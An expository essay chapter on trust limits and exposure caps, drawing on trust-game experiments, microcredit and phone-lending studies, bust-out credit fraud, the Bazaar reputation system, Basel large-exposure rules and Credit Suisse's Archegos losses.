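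*Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) describes a related model in which players trust each other only if the other side treats trust as a favor it must return, at once or later. Under the net-benefit rule, the return comes first.

Turnover is the wrong measure of benefit. Suppose a shopkeeper buys $1,000 of goods a month from a supplier and pays on delivery. She resells them for $1,150 and spends $100 on rent, wages and transport, leaving a profit of $50. After 20 months, the supplier asks her to start paying in advance. The table shows three ways she could set a limit on her advance payments, and what would happen under each if he took the full amount and delivered nothing.

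| Limit set by | Limit after 20 months | Compared with never having started |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | $20,000 | She is $19,000 worse off |
| Gross profit | $3,000 | She is $2,000 worse off |
| Net benefit | $1,000 | She breaks even |

She passed most of the $20,000 on to others, so she can't use it to cover a theft. Turnover is also easy to inflate. A borrower can take an interest-free loan of $1,000, repay it a week later, and do this fifty times in a year. His record then shows $50,000 in loans repaid on time, but the lender has earned nothing. If each loan cost $2 to process, the lender has lost $100.

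A benefit must be final before it counts toward the limit, because profit on goods that customers may still return, or a payment the bank may reverse, can disappear just when the truster needs it. The limit applies to the whole balance at risk, so a bookkeeper who has saved a firm $5,000 should not have access to an account that holds $80,000, even if he normally pays out only $5,000 a month.

The shopkeeper could build up a net benefit without taking a risk because she paid on delivery. A lender has to risk something on the first loan. If he is willing to lose a starting stake of s, and N is the net benefit he has received so far, the rule becomes

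L ≤ s + N.

His net loss is then at most s, however long the cheat waits. The same bound applies to each customer in a portfolio, so if the lender gives 1,000 customers a starting stake of $50 each and they all default on the same day, his net loss is at most $50,000. But customers who can open new accounts for less than $50 each could take far more.

The net-benefit rule does not make anyone honest, so a patient cheat may still wait and take the limit, costing the truster years of profit. The limit also rises slowly. If a lender makes a net profit of 1% a month on the amount he lends and always lends up to the limit, the limit grows by 1% a month and takes more than 38 years to rise from $100 to $10,000. Even at 3% a month, it takes 13 years.

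### What slowness costs honest parties

The honest seller from the earlier example earns 7.5% a month on his limit. With the full $40,000 from the start, his trade is worth $60,000 to him, counting the current month. Suppose instead that his customers start him at $4,000 and raise the limit by just under 3.2% a month, because they fear cheats who earn only 2%. He reaches $40,000 after about six years, and the trade is worth about $13,000 to him today. He will leave if he has a better offer elsewhere, but a cheat who wants the first $4,000 will still come.

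Raising the limit slowly may cost honest sellers far more than it saves customers. Suppose that two of every 100 sellers are patient cheats, and the slow schedule leads them to steal $4,000 each instead of $40,000. This saves customers $72,000 but costs the 98 honest sellers about $4.6 million in lost trade. Discounting future trade by 5% a month makes delay unusually expensive, but even a tenth of that loss would far exceed the customers' savings.

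The customers may choose the slow schedule anyway, because they bear the losses from theft while the sellers bear most of the cost of delay. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) analyzed this conflict in *Building trust* by comparing two versions of a repeated game. In the gradual version, a sender can offer low, medium or high trust, and in the other she can offer only high trust or none. In theory, the extra options never make the sender worse off, but they can reduce an honest receiver's payoff and the pair's combined payoff.

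In one version of their game, the two players earn 39 points between them in a round without trust. If the receiver honors the sender's trust, they earn 54 points at the low level, 80 at the medium level and 98 at the high level. An honest pair that spends one round at low trust and one at medium trust therefore earns 62 points less than a pair that starts at high trust. But starting at low trust leaves the sender with 20 points instead of none if the receiver cheats in the first round.

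Whether the protection is worth the delay depends on how common trustworthy receivers are. When they are rare, a sender who can't start small won't trust anyone, so gradual trust helps both sides. For the seller, $13,000 is better than no trade. When trustworthy receivers are common enough, the sender would risk trusting fully anyway, so the small steps mainly delay honest trade. Kartal and colleagues found, both in theory and in the laboratory, that starting small can lower the players' combined earnings in that case.

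The truster can sometimes avoid the delay by paying more for honest work, as Klein and Leffler's theory suggests. Raising a party's monthly earnings from 2% to 5% of a $10,000 limit costs her $300 a month. She can then offer the full limit at once to someone she would otherwise have to test for 12 years, but she loses $10,000 if he is less patient than she thinks.

A pledge can have the same effect. Suppose the 2% earner pledges a van worth $6,000, which he can keep driving unless he defaults. If he takes the $10,000 limit and defaults, he loses the van and gains only $4,000. Staying honest at the ceiling is also worth $4,000, so a slightly more valuable van would keep him honest. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) models a borrower who faces a series of lenders and finds that owning an asset he can pledge gives him much more scope to build a reputation, but only if the asset's price is neither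 very low nor very high relative to his other income. Outside that range, he would rather sell the asset than borrow against it.

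## Rising limits in experiments and in lending

A rising limit exposes some cheats early, and it may also keep some people honest because those who repay are trusted with more later. Laboratory experiments have tested whether starting with small stakes leads to more cooperation, and studies of lending show how borrowers respond when repayment earns them better terms.

### Dividing the stakes between two rounds

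In *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006), 110 students at the University of Wisconsin played a two-round game. In each round, both players held the same number of points and chose whether to keep them or give them up. If a player gave them up, the partner received three times as many. With 4 points each, both players ended up with 12 if both gave and 4 if both kept. If only one gave, the giver got nothing and the other player got 16. Each player earned more by keeping, whatever the partner did, but the pair earned the most if both gave.

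Each player had 10 points, which a computer divided at random among the rounds. The students played 20 of these games, each with a new partner. A pair that never gave earned 20 points between them, and a pair that always gave earned 60. The table shows some of the divisions.

| Share of the stakes in round two | Players who gave in round one | Players who gave in round two | Average earnings of a pair |
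|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Starting small raised cooperation in the first round and total earnings, as long as the first-round stakes were not too small. Pairs earned most with 60% of the stakes in round two, but only 1.5 points more than with an equal split. With 90% in round two, most players gave away their single point in round one and then kept the other nine.

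Even at the best division, most of the benefit came from the first, smaller round. Each gift adds twice its size to the pair's earnings, so gifts added about 8.8 points in round one and only 3.8 in round two.

In games with something at stake in both rounds, players gave 44% of the time in round one and 20% in round two, the last round. Both players gave in round one of 232 games. In round two of these games, both gave again in only 26, one betrayed the other in 79, and both kept their points in 127. Players therefore gave 28% of the time after a round of mutual giving, compared with 17% after any other first round. Mutual giving in round one was some evidence that a player would give again, but anyone who relied on it would have been betrayed about seven times in ten.

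The players knew that round two was the last, so in that round they had no future gains to protect, like a seller about to retire. They became less generous with practice. In the last ten games they gave 35% of the time in round one and 11% in round two.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, let the players choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. Each player proposed a division, and the computer picked one of the two at random. Of the 44 students who played 20 games, 61% put more of the stakes in round one on average during the first six games. In the last six, 54% put more in round two. Another 22 students played 40 games, and the proportion who put more in round two rose from 45% to 64%. The best division again put 60% of the stakes in round two.

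In the last ten of the 20 games, pairs who chose their own division earned about 10% more than pairs in the original experiment. They chose better divisions than the computer's random ones, but that may explain only part of the difference. Even when 40% to 60% of the stakes were in round two, pairs earned about 19% more if a player had chosen the division than if the computer had. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players saw a sensible proposal as a sign of good intentions.

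The evidence for this is mixed. In an earlier version of the paper, Andreoni and colleagues found that the 10% gain in the later games passed their strictest statistical test. After they allowed for the effect of the division itself, the gain fell by about half and no longer passed. Over all 20 games, the gain was too small to be reliable. A proposal may also lose its value as a signal once players who plan to betray their partners in round two learn to propose the same division as honest players. Even at the best division, no more than about a fifth of players gave in both rounds.

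### Small steps without a known last round

Kartal and colleagues compared gradual trust, in low, medium and high steps, with all-or-nothing trust in laboratory games that had no known final round. They had 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz play games in which each round had a 75% chance of leading to another with the same partner. The players knew that one of the eight receivers in each group was a computer that always honored trust.

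A selfish receiver in the gradual version would earn most by honoring low trust, to pass for the honest computer, and then cheating when the sender moved to medium. Many receivers said afterward that they had honored low trust so that the sender would trust them with more. The medium step matters because it can expose a patient cheat before he gets the full amount. In the basic game, human receivers honored 59% of low-trust opening offers, 29% of medium and 24% of high.

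Kartal and colleagues ran the two versions with four sets of payoffs and partners. In the table, 0% means a pair earned no more than if the sender never trusted the receiver, and 100% means they earned as much as if the sender trusted fully and the receiver honored that trust every time.

| Game | Gains achieved with small steps | Gains achieved with all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 33% | 46% |
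| Sender loses more if betrayed | 27% | 31% |
| Sender gains less from honest trade | 38% | 38% |
| Sender gains less, and three of eight receivers are computers that always cheat | 13% | 1% |

As the theory predicted, small steps lowered joint earnings in the basic game, where most senders were willing to trust fully anyway. They raised joint earnings in the last game, where most senders who could not start small refused to trust at all. The other two differences were not statistically significant.

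In theory, small steps should have helped senders in all four games, but they clearly helped only in the last, where senders roughly broke even instead of losing money. One reason is that receivers tended to be more honest when senders could not offer partial trust. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may discourage people who would have behaved well anyway, or may make receivers think harder about their own interests.

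Even so, individual senders in the gradual version did best when they started with low trust and worst when they started with high trust.

### The promise of cheaper loans in South Africa

Lenders can make repayment more attractive by promising better terms on the next loan. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, tested such a promise with one of South Africa's largest lenders to the working poor. The lender's median loan was 1,000 rand ($150), about a third of its median borrower's monthly income. Most loans ran for four months, and the lender normally charged interest of 7.75% to 11.75% a month.

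The lender wrote to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records, and 4,348 took out loans, nearly all at a reduced rate. When the paperwork was complete, branch managers told a randomly chosen 47% of these borrowers that they could keep their rate on further loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. The rest had their rate for the current loan only. Because borrowers learned of the promise only after agreeing to their loans, it could not have affected who chose to borrow.

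The promise reduced the average share of debt past due by 1.9 percentage points, against an overall average of 9%. The share of months in arrears fell by 2.8 points from an average of 22%, and the share of accounts in collection fell by 2.5 points from 12%. Relative to those averages, default fell by between 13% and 21%. Each extra percentage point of discount on the monthly rate reduced default by about 4%.

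These effects are substantial for a modest reward. The average discount was 3.5 percentage points a month, worth at most $21 on a $150 loan over four months. Even three more loans in the year would save a borrower only $63, so the promise alone would not stop someone who intended to keep the $150. But the lender already gave reliable borrowers larger loans, reported defaulters to credit bureaus, and could take them to court or have their wages docked. The promise probably changed the behavior of borrowers for whom these incentives were almost enough to ensure repayment.

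The experiment tested a lower price for future credit. A promise of larger loans might work differently, because a higher limit increases the balance at risk as well as the value of staying honest, while a lower price increases only the value of staying honest.

The borrowers in this experiment had also repaid before. The lender's repeat customers defaulted about 15% of the time, and its first-time customers defaulted twice as often. Many of those who defaulted on a first loan would never have received a second, so the gap does not prove that a good record makes people more reliable.

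### Fingerprints in Malawi

A lender can refuse a defaulter's next application only if it recognizes him. *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* (Giné, Goldberg and Yang, 2012) studied this problem in rural Malawi, where many people had no reliable identity documents and a defaulter could apply again under another name. Lenders relied on loan officers to remember faces. In the study area, half of the officers had been at their branch for two years or less, and they issued an average of 104 loans each for the project alone.

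Farmers in the experiment applied for loans of seed, fertilizer and other supplies to grow paprika. Giné and colleagues chose some groups of farmers at random and took their fingerprints as part of the application. They told the farmers that other lenders might see their fingerprints and credit histories, although Malawi had no credit bureau at the time.

Fingerprinting greatly increased repayment among the riskiest fifth of borrowers. Two months after the due date, those who had been fingerprinted had repaid 92.2% of their loans on average, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. Fingerprinting had no effect on the other four-fifths, so the average improvement across all borrowers was about five percentage points.

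The gain among the riskiest farmers may be somewhat exaggerated. Giné and colleagues predicted each farmer's risk from the repayment records of the farmers they had not fingerprinted. This method tends to put some of those farmers in the riskiest group merely because they had bad luck, which makes the unfingerprinted farmers in that group look worse than they are.

Fingerprinting raised the continuation value in the condition for cashing in. Only 6.7% of the farmers had held a loan from a formal lender in the previous year, and the lender in the experiment had supplied about a third of those loans. A farmer it refused would have had few alternatives. Without fingerprints, he could default and still hope to borrow from the same lender again.

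The fingerprinted farmers also took smaller loans, and the riskiest ones diverted less of their seed and fertilizer from the paprika crop. Loan officers approved and monitored both groups in the same way, so the differences came from the farmers. Giné and colleagues estimated that the benefits of fingerprinting were 2.34 times its cost.

### Phone loans that grow with each repayment

Mobile-phone lenders use rising limits more directly, lending small sums without collateral and offering a larger loan after each repayment. *How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives?*, a study in Management Science, compared similar borrowers who received loans of different sizes because of quirks in one such lender's rules. First-time borrowers who received larger loans were more likely to default, but repeat borrowers whose loans grew by more were substantially less likely to default.

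The first result supports starting small, which may be because a larger loan is harder to repay, more tempting to keep, or both. The study attributes the second result to experienced borrowers taking a large increase as a sign that more will follow, which gives them more to lose by defaulting.

This also fits the waiting rule, under which a cheat holds off as long as he expects the limit to grow fast enough. A rising limit gives both honest borrowers and those who plan to default later on a bigger loan a reason to repay. The study found signs of strategic repayment, especially among borrowers who moved quickly from one loan to the next. *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (Carlson, 2018), an earlier study of a digital lender in Africa, raised the possibility that borrowers repay until they reach a large loan and then default on it. Low default among borrowers whose limits are still rising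 is therefore weak evidence that the lender has screened out the cheats.

Suppose a lender charges 10% interest on each loan, starts at $10, and doubles the limit after each repayment until it reaches $160. A patient cheat repays $10, $20, $40 and $80, then keeps the $160. He has defaulted on only one loan in five, or 20%, but the lender has lost $160 of the $310 it lent him, or 52%. Subtracting the $15 he paid in interest leaves a loss of $145, before the lender's own costs. To detect this pattern, a lender needs to measure default by value as well as by number of loans, and to look separately at borrowers who have reached the maximum limit.

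### Borrowers who can't pay and borrowers who won't

All of these studies measure repayment, which depends on money as well as honesty. A borrower may lose his job and be unable to pay, or he may have the money and keep it. Some cases fall between the two. A Malawian farmer who uses his fertilizer on another crop may harvest too little paprika to repay his loan, a shortfall he could have avoided.

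Karlan and Zinman could not observe why their borrowers defaulted. The promise of a lower rate may have persuaded some people to repay with money they already had, and others to work more hours or spend less. It could not have helped someone who had no way of raising the money. The 13% to 21% fall in default is therefore an estimate of the effect of this one incentive. Some of the borrowers who still defaulted may have been able to pay but needed a stronger incentive.

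Some borrowers who default need only a reminder to repay. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* examined repayment plans for people who had defaulted on digital loans in sub-Saharan Africa. The plans led more borrowers to settle their debts, and reminders accounted for up to 69% of the effect. A borrower who pays after a reminder had or could find the money, and probably wasn't planning to disappear.

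Some borrowers don't understand the loans they take. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson studied a digital loan in Malawi with a basic charge of 10% for 15 days. Most borrowers didn't know the terms, repaid late and incurred substantial late fees. A short lesson by phone improved their knowledge but did not make them repay on time. It also modestly increased demand for loans, which raised the chance that a borrower would ever default. A promised increase in the limit can't do much to motivate borrowers who don't know how to earn it.

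The difference matters when a lender decides how to respond to a missed payment. Cutting a borrower off after one late payment punishes forgetfulness as severely as theft, and it removes his reason to repay what he still owes. The lender can instead freeze his limit, send a reminder and offer a repayment plan. This costs little, because a frozen limit doesn't increase the balance at risk. Raising the limit of someone who is struggling to pay can worsen his problem and increase the lender's loss.

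### Bust-out fraud

In bust-out fraud, a borrower builds a good credit record so he can borrow to the limit and vanish. He opens several credit cards, makes small purchases and pays every bill on time. The banks raise his limits, and other banks see his record and offer him more cards. He then spends everything he can within a few days and stops paying.

Suppose a borrower who plans to default has ten credit cards whose limits each rise from $500 to $10,000 over two years. The total he can take grows from $5,000 to $100,000, about 13% a month. With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, he gains by waiting even if he earns nothing from the cards in the meantime. He may also be able to take more than the limit. If he pays off a card that has reached its limit with a check that will bounce, and the bank restores his credit before the check bounces, he can spend the $10,000 twice.

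In February 2013, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people in a scheme of this kind. According to the Justice Department's statement, the group invented more than 7,000 identities and used them to get over 25,000 credit cards. Businesses and financial institutions had confirmed losses of more than $200 million, or about $28,600 per identity and $8,000 per card.

Prosecutors said the group invented a person with forged documents and a credit file, inflated that person's credit by giving false information to the credit bureaus, and then ran up large debts. The group could therefore fake some of the evidence that lenders used to set their limits, instead of earning all of it through months of real repayments.

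Rising limits accounted for most of the loss. If each of the 25,000 cards had carried a fixed $500 limit that the group could use only once, the loss could not have exceeded $12.5 million. But fixed $500 limits would have made the cards much less useful to honest customers.

Nobody knows exactly how much lenders lose to bust-outs. An invented person doesn't complain to the bank, so the bank may write off the debt as an ordinary default. The consulting firm Auriemma estimated that invented identities cost U.S. lenders $6 billion in 2016, a widely cited figure that the Federal Reserve repeated in 2019. The estimate is old and doesn't match bust-out fraud exactly, because some people commit bust-outs under their real names and some invented borrowers default without building up a record first.

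### When rising limits work

Rising limits and other rewards for repayment have worked fairly well on ordinary borrowers, some of whom repay more reliably when they have future credit to lose. There is much less evidence that these rewards expose people who set out to steal. The South African and Malawian experiments measured repayment over a single loan, so they could not have detected a cheat who was waiting for a much larger loan.

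A lasting identity helps because it stops a defaulter from starting over, as the fingerprints did in Malawi. It also has to belong to a real person. The people behind the invented borrowers in the New Jersey case maintained the names and credit files long enough to get high limits, but lost nothing when those names became worthless.

The borrower must also value future credit from this lender in particular. Karlan and Zinman report that informal moneylenders in South Africa charged at least 30% a month. A borrower whose only alternative is a moneylender saves about $27 a month by borrowing $150 at 11.75% a month instead. If he expects to borrow continuously and discounts by a factor of 0.95 a month, access to the cheaper loan is worth about $520 to him, far more than the $150 he could keep by defaulting. But if another lender will offer him the same terms the next day, future credit from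 this lender is worth nothing to him.

Shared records can prevent this by warning the other lender. They can also make fraud more profitable, because a borrower who pays one bank on time becomes more attractive to ten others. If those banks see only his perfect payment history, they may all raise his limit at the same time. Lenders therefore need to share current debts and recent applications as well as past payments. Information about current debts may still come too late if he uses all his cards in the same weekend, so someone also has to limit his total credit across linked accounts.

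Finally, the limit has to stop rising at some point, or a patient cheat can keep waiting for a larger sum. If the phone lender in the earlier example stopped at $80 instead of $160, its net loss to each patient cheat would fall from $145 to $73. But it would also give up $8 in interest on each later loan to an honest borrower who wanted $160. With one cheat for every nine honest borrowers, the lost interest would cancel out the saving after one more loan to each honest borrower. The lender might reasonably prefer the higher ceiling, unless one person could open hundreds of accounts.

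## Exposure caps that no record can lift

A phone lender that never lends anyone more than $160, however many loans they have repaid, has set an exposure cap. A rising limit depends on the lender's opinion of the borrower, so a borrower can raise it by fooling the lender. The cap stays at $160 even if the lender is fooled. With 1,000 borrowers, this lender can lose at most $160,000 at once, even if every borrower builds up a good record and then defaults.

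A cap can also be stricter than the net-benefit rule, which keeps a limit at or below the profit the trusted party has already brought in. Suppose a shop has earned $1 million from a supplier over 20 years. The net-benefit rule would allow the shop to pay the supplier up to $1 million in advance. But the owner spent most of those profits long ago, and losing that much would close the shop. A cap of $50,000 would keep the shop open even if the supplier took the whole advance and delivered nothing.

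### What the cap counts

Suppose a firm lets its bookkeeper make payments of up to $1,000 without approval. He can take $50,000 in an afternoon by making 50 of them. If the firm caps his payments at $2,000 a day but checks the account only once a month, he can take $44,000 over 22 working days. The firm can instead limit him to a total of $5,000 between checks. Once he reaches that limit, he can't pay out more until someone checks the earlier payments, so a late check delays the firm's bills but doesn't increase its possible loss.

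The firm also has to choose whether to cap the full amount at risk or the expected loss. A $10,000 loan with a 1% chance of default, from which the lender would recover 40%, has an expected loss of $60. If the lender caps expected loss at $60 and later cuts its estimate of default to 0.1% because the borrower has always paid on time, the borrower's record has raised the largest allowed loan from $10,000 to $100,000. A cap on face value avoids this, but under it, a loan backed by $9,000 in cash counts the same as one backed by nothing. The lender can account for the cash by subtracting collateral it already holds, without relying on its own opinion of the borrower.

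### Many accounts and many small sales

A cap on each account does little if one person can open many. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) describes an eBay user who stole $717,000 from about 5,000 people through more than 250 accounts. The average was less than $2,900 per account and about $143 per victim. If the thefts had been spread evenly, a cap of $3,000 per account would have allowed all of them. The card fraud ring in New Jersey split its borrowing among 7,000 invented identities. An operator of AI agents has a similar problem if each agent has its own budget.

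Post and colleagues tied the cap to successful trade with other people, which a user can't create by opening extra accounts. A marketplace could instead ask for identity documents, but people forge them. It could also demand a deposit as large as the cap for each account, but many honest sellers couldn't afford that.

### How Bazaar limits a sale

Bazaar records past trade as a network of links between accounts. When a buyer reports that a sale went well, Bazaar links the buyer's account to the seller's and gives the link a weight equal to the price. Further successful sales between the two add to that weight, so sales of $5 and $10 produce a link with a weight of $15.

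Before each new sale, Bazaar calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller. A route can carry no more than its lowest-capacity link, and routes that share a link must share its capacity. If the total flow is less than the price, Bazaar flags the sale, and the marketplace can refuse it.

Post and colleagues illustrate this with four accounts. A wants to buy something from D for $10, and they have never traded. A has a $10 link to B, who has a $2 link to D. A also has a $15 link to C, who has a $10 link to D. The route through B can carry $2 and the route through C can carry $10, so the maximum flow is $12, which is enough for the sale to go ahead.

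Bazaar then puts $10 of this capacity on hold, for example $2 through B and $8 through C, until A reports what happened. The table shows the links at each stage.

| Stage | A–B | B–D | A–C | C–D | A–D | Most that A could now pay D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $10 | $2 | $15 | $10 | none | $12 |
| Waiting for A's report | $8 | $0 | $7 | $2 | none | $2 |
| A reports success | $10 | $2 | $15 | $10 | $10 | $22 |
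| A is neutral or never reports | $10 | $2 | $15 | $10 | none | $12 |
| A reports a bad sale | $8 | $0 | $7 | $2 | none | $2 |

The hold deals with reputation lag. Under Bazaar, each of Richardson's unfinished sales would have used up part of his capacity, even before anyone complained.

Extra accounts don't help D either. He can open a hundred and record $1 million of fake sales among them, but every route from an honest buyer to any of them still passes through his links to B and C. Those links total $12, so he can steal at most $12 from everyone combined. Likewise, a gang can take no more than the total weight of the links between its members' accounts and honest ones.

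A newcomer has no links, so he can't sell anything. Bazaar lets his friends in the marketplace vouch for him by creating links, which they lose if he cheats. Or he can leave a deposit with the operator, who gives him links of the same total value to random accounts. If he uses them to steal $100, he forfeits $100 of his deposit.

### A bound that grows with trade

D's $12 caps what he can steal across all the accounts he controls, but the cap grows with his honest sales. A seller who completes $40,000 of honest sales can then steal up to $40,000. For each person, Bazaar therefore works like a rising limit tied to turnover instead of net benefit.

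A cheat could also build up this capacity quickly, because Bazaar's links have no direction and purchases count as much as sales. He could buy $5,000 of gold coins from honest dealers, leave the dealers good feedback, and resell the coins elsewhere at a small loss. He would then have $5,000 of capacity to cheat other buyers. To truly cap exposure, the marketplace would also need a fixed ceiling on the total weight of each group's links to the rest of the market.

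The bound also depends on victims reporting fraud. If A says nothing, Bazaar eventually releases the hold and D can use the same $12 again. A has already lost $10 to D, and complaining also shrinks A's own links from $25 to $15. Post and colleagues point out that this penalty discourages false complaints, but it also gives a real victim a reason to keep quiet. B and C also lose some of their links, although they did nothing wrong.

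### The test on eBay data

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 8.9 million pieces of feedback left over 90 days in five categories of goods on eBay's British site. They built the map from a random 80% of the data and simulated sales with the rest. When they made 1% of users malicious and let them cheat random buyers until Bazaar stopped them, none of them stole more than the value of their earlier successful trade. The design guarantees this as long as victims complain, so the result mainly confirms that the program worked.

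It was harder to predict how often Bazaar would wrongly flag honest users' sales. It flagged 1.1% of good sales in clothes and in collectibles, 2.4% in home and garden, 3.2% in computing and 4.7% in electronics. These figures cover only users with at least five transactions, since most newer users would have had too few links for a fair test. A longer history would have given everyone more links and probably reduced the errors.

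To estimate the benefit, Post and colleagues added up the value of each seller's sales with negative feedback and subtracted the value of those with positive feedback. The excess came to £164,791, or 36% of the value of all sales with negative feedback. Bazaar would have flagged these sales, though some of the buyers may have been disappointed rather than defrauded.

Given the error rates and the average price and number of sales in each category, Bazaar would have interrupted about £3.1 million of honest trade, almost 19 times the value of the bad sales it would have caught. Refusing all flagged sales would therefore not be worthwhile, but the marketplace could send them to escrow instead. Honest sellers would then wait longer for their money without losing the sale.

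### Acquaintances who insure one another

Bazaar doesn't repay a buyer who loses money. *TrustDavis* (DeFigueiredo and Barr, 2005) proposed a system in which people who know each other would repay such losses. Each participant publishes references for people she trusts. A reference is an offer to pay up to an amount she chooses if that person cheats, and it can cover only one sale at a time.

In their example, a buyer wants to pay $150 to a seller she doesn't know. Her friend Ann vouches for the seller up to $100 and for her own friend Ben up to $50, and Ben vouches for the seller up to $50. If the seller takes the money and disappears, Ann pays the buyer $100 and Ben pays $50. If Ben refuses, Ann pays his share too. Either way, the buyer loses nothing, and Ann can't lose more than $150.

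The buyer could also receive the goods and claim they never arrived. DeFigueiredo and Barr therefore have each insurer limit her liability to the smaller of the amounts for which she trusts the buyer and the seller. If Ann trusts the seller for $100 but the buyer for only $30, she insures $30 of the sale unless someone else will vouch for the buyer.

An insurer who puts much of her money behind one person has to charge a premium higher than the average loss. Suppose she has a 1% chance of having to pay $100, which makes the average loss $1. By DeFigueiredo and Barr's formula, she needs a premium of at least $1.38 to keep her savings growing in the long run if $100 is half of her savings, and $2.39 if it is 90%.

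They also suggest how she can avoid risking her original savings on strangers. At first, she vouches only for people she fully trusts or who have left her a deposit. When she later gains $20 more from a trade than she would have from her next-best option, she might put $5 of that gain in a fund to vouch for that trading partner. If he cheats, she loses only money she earned through the system. This resembles the net-benefit rule, except that she has set the money aside, so she can't have spent it.

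TrustDavis was only a proposal. DeFigueiredo and Barr left future simulations to test how long buyers would wait for insurance and how badly it would harm the system if insurers misjudged the risk. TrustDavis also relies on insurers paying after a dispute.

### A quarter of a bank's capital

A bank's cap on its exposure to each client is fixed relative to the bank's own size. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard, an international rule for banks, limits a bank's total exposure to one client or group of connected clients to 25% of its Tier 1 (core) capital, roughly the shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The limit is 15% for exposures between the world's most important banks. The committee issued the standard in 2014, and it came into force on 1 January 2019, according to FSI's *Large exposures standard* (2022).

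Banks already had to hold more capital against riskier loans, but those rules assume that a bank lends to a huge number of small borrowers, so they don't protect it from the sudden failure of one large client. The 25% limit is meant to let the bank survive that failure even if it thought the client was perfectly safe. The bank counts an ordinary loan at its full value in the accounts, even if the borrower has a good credit rating. It can subtract some financial collateral and guarantees, but must then count an exposure to whoever provided the protection. The rule exempts lending to governments.

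Suppose a bank with $1 billion of Tier 1 capital lends $100 million to each of three companies. Each loan is below the $250 million limit, but if one family controls all three companies, the bank has lent $300 million to a single group and broken the rule. The Basel Committee requires banks to add such loans together because clients in such a group would very likely fail together.

Companies can be connected without a common owner. A supplier that makes half its sales to one customer may fail when the customer does, and two firms may both depend on the same project to repay their loans. A bank must look for such economic links when its exposure to a single client exceeds 5% of its capital. Six linked firms that each borrowed 4.9% of the bank's capital would together owe 29.4% without triggering that check.

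Deciding who belongs to a group takes judgment. The BIS, the international organization that hosts the committee, lists this among the reasons the standard is hard to enforce. Wyelands, a British bank, joined a family-controlled group of companies called GFG in 2016. Britain's bank regulator, the PRA, found that Wyelands had far exceeded its limits without noticing because it had failed to identify borrowers connected to GFG. The PRA considered a fine of £8.5 million justified but didn't impose it, because the bank was closing and had little money left.

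### Archegos and the limits that moved

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, a firm that invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021. The bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a special committee of its board, describes how the bank knew who its client was and had limits on its exposure to the firm, but didn't enforce them.

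Archegos bet on shares through swaps with Credit Suisse. The bank paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank bought the same shares so that its gains and losses would cancel out. If Archegos couldn't pay after a fall, the bank would bear the loss on the shares, minus the margin Archegos had deposited as security.

In 2019, at Archegos's request, the bank cut the standard margin on new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so if Archegos deposited $7.5 million on a $100 million position and the shares doubled, the same $7.5 million secured a $200 million position.

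The bank set a $20 million limit on its *potential exposure* to Archegos, a model's estimate of the bank's loss in a bad but not extreme case. It also set a $250 million limit on its loss in a simulated market crash. The table shows what happened when Archegos exceeded these and other limits.

| Date | Breach or warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure of $203 million, ten times the limit | The business said it was comfortable with the margin |
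| August 2020 | Simulated crash loss of $847 million, over three times the limit | From September, the bank used a milder crash, and Archegos still exceeded the limit |
| Fall 2020 | Archegos exceeded the limit of the subsidiary that held its swaps | The bank raised that limit temporarily, then moved the swaps to a subsidiary with a higher one |
| February 2021 | Archegos was still over its limits, and the bank had just cut its credit rating | The bank raised the two main limits to $50 million and $500 million |
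| 8 March 2021 | Positions of $20 billion, four times the next-largest client's | A committee decided to ask for $250 million more margin if talks stalled, but the bank never collected it |

The bank's guidance set a maximum potential exposure of $10 million for a client with Archegos's new rating, so the raised limit was five times that maximum. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on its swaps. FINMA's *Archegos* (2023), a statement by the Swiss regulator, notes that the bank apparently never considered withholding the money, or suspending payment until Archegos provided more collateral.

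Staff had some reason to doubt the warnings. The bank had changed its exposure model in January 2020, and errors in the data had produced some false alarms. One more breach would also have attracted little attention, because so many stayed open for months. An internal audit in October 2020 found 1,004 open breaches across the bank's clients. They had lasted an average of 100 days, and most were caused by market movements.

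The model also erred in the other direction, putting the potential exposure near zero three weeks before the default. The crash tests simulated a fall in the whole market, in which Archegos's bets against stock indexes would have offset some of its losses. Instead, a few stocks that Archegos held in huge amounts fell on their own. A limit on the face value of the positions would not have relied on either calculation. If the bank had capped Archegos's positions at $5 billion, the size of its next-largest client, and lost the same proportion, it would have lost about $1.1 billion.

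Even that limit would have applied to only one bank. Just before it defaulted, Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. It had built similar positions at several banks, so the banks competed for the same buyers when they sold the shares. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley about $1 billion. A client can split its borrowing among lenders, just as a fraudster splits sales among accounts, and no lender's own cap can prevent this.

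The special committee thought it likely that Archegos had deceived Credit Suisse about the extent of its positions, but found no fraud or ill intent among the bank's staff, who wanted to keep a valued client. When the risk department suggested asking for $1 billion more margin, staff in the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The manager responsible for controlling risk within the business had worked in sales and had covered Archegos for years. The traders did not check the credit limits before a trade, so a breach produced a report but didn't stop the next trade. In its last two weeks, Archegos added almost $1.5 billion of new bets on rising prices.

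### What a cap costs and who can waive it

A cap guarantees a maximum loss only if it covers everything the trusted party could take, counts connected parties together, and blocks a transaction before the money leaves. It doesn't make anyone honest, because if it halves both what a seller can steal and what he can earn honestly, it doesn't change which option makes him more money.

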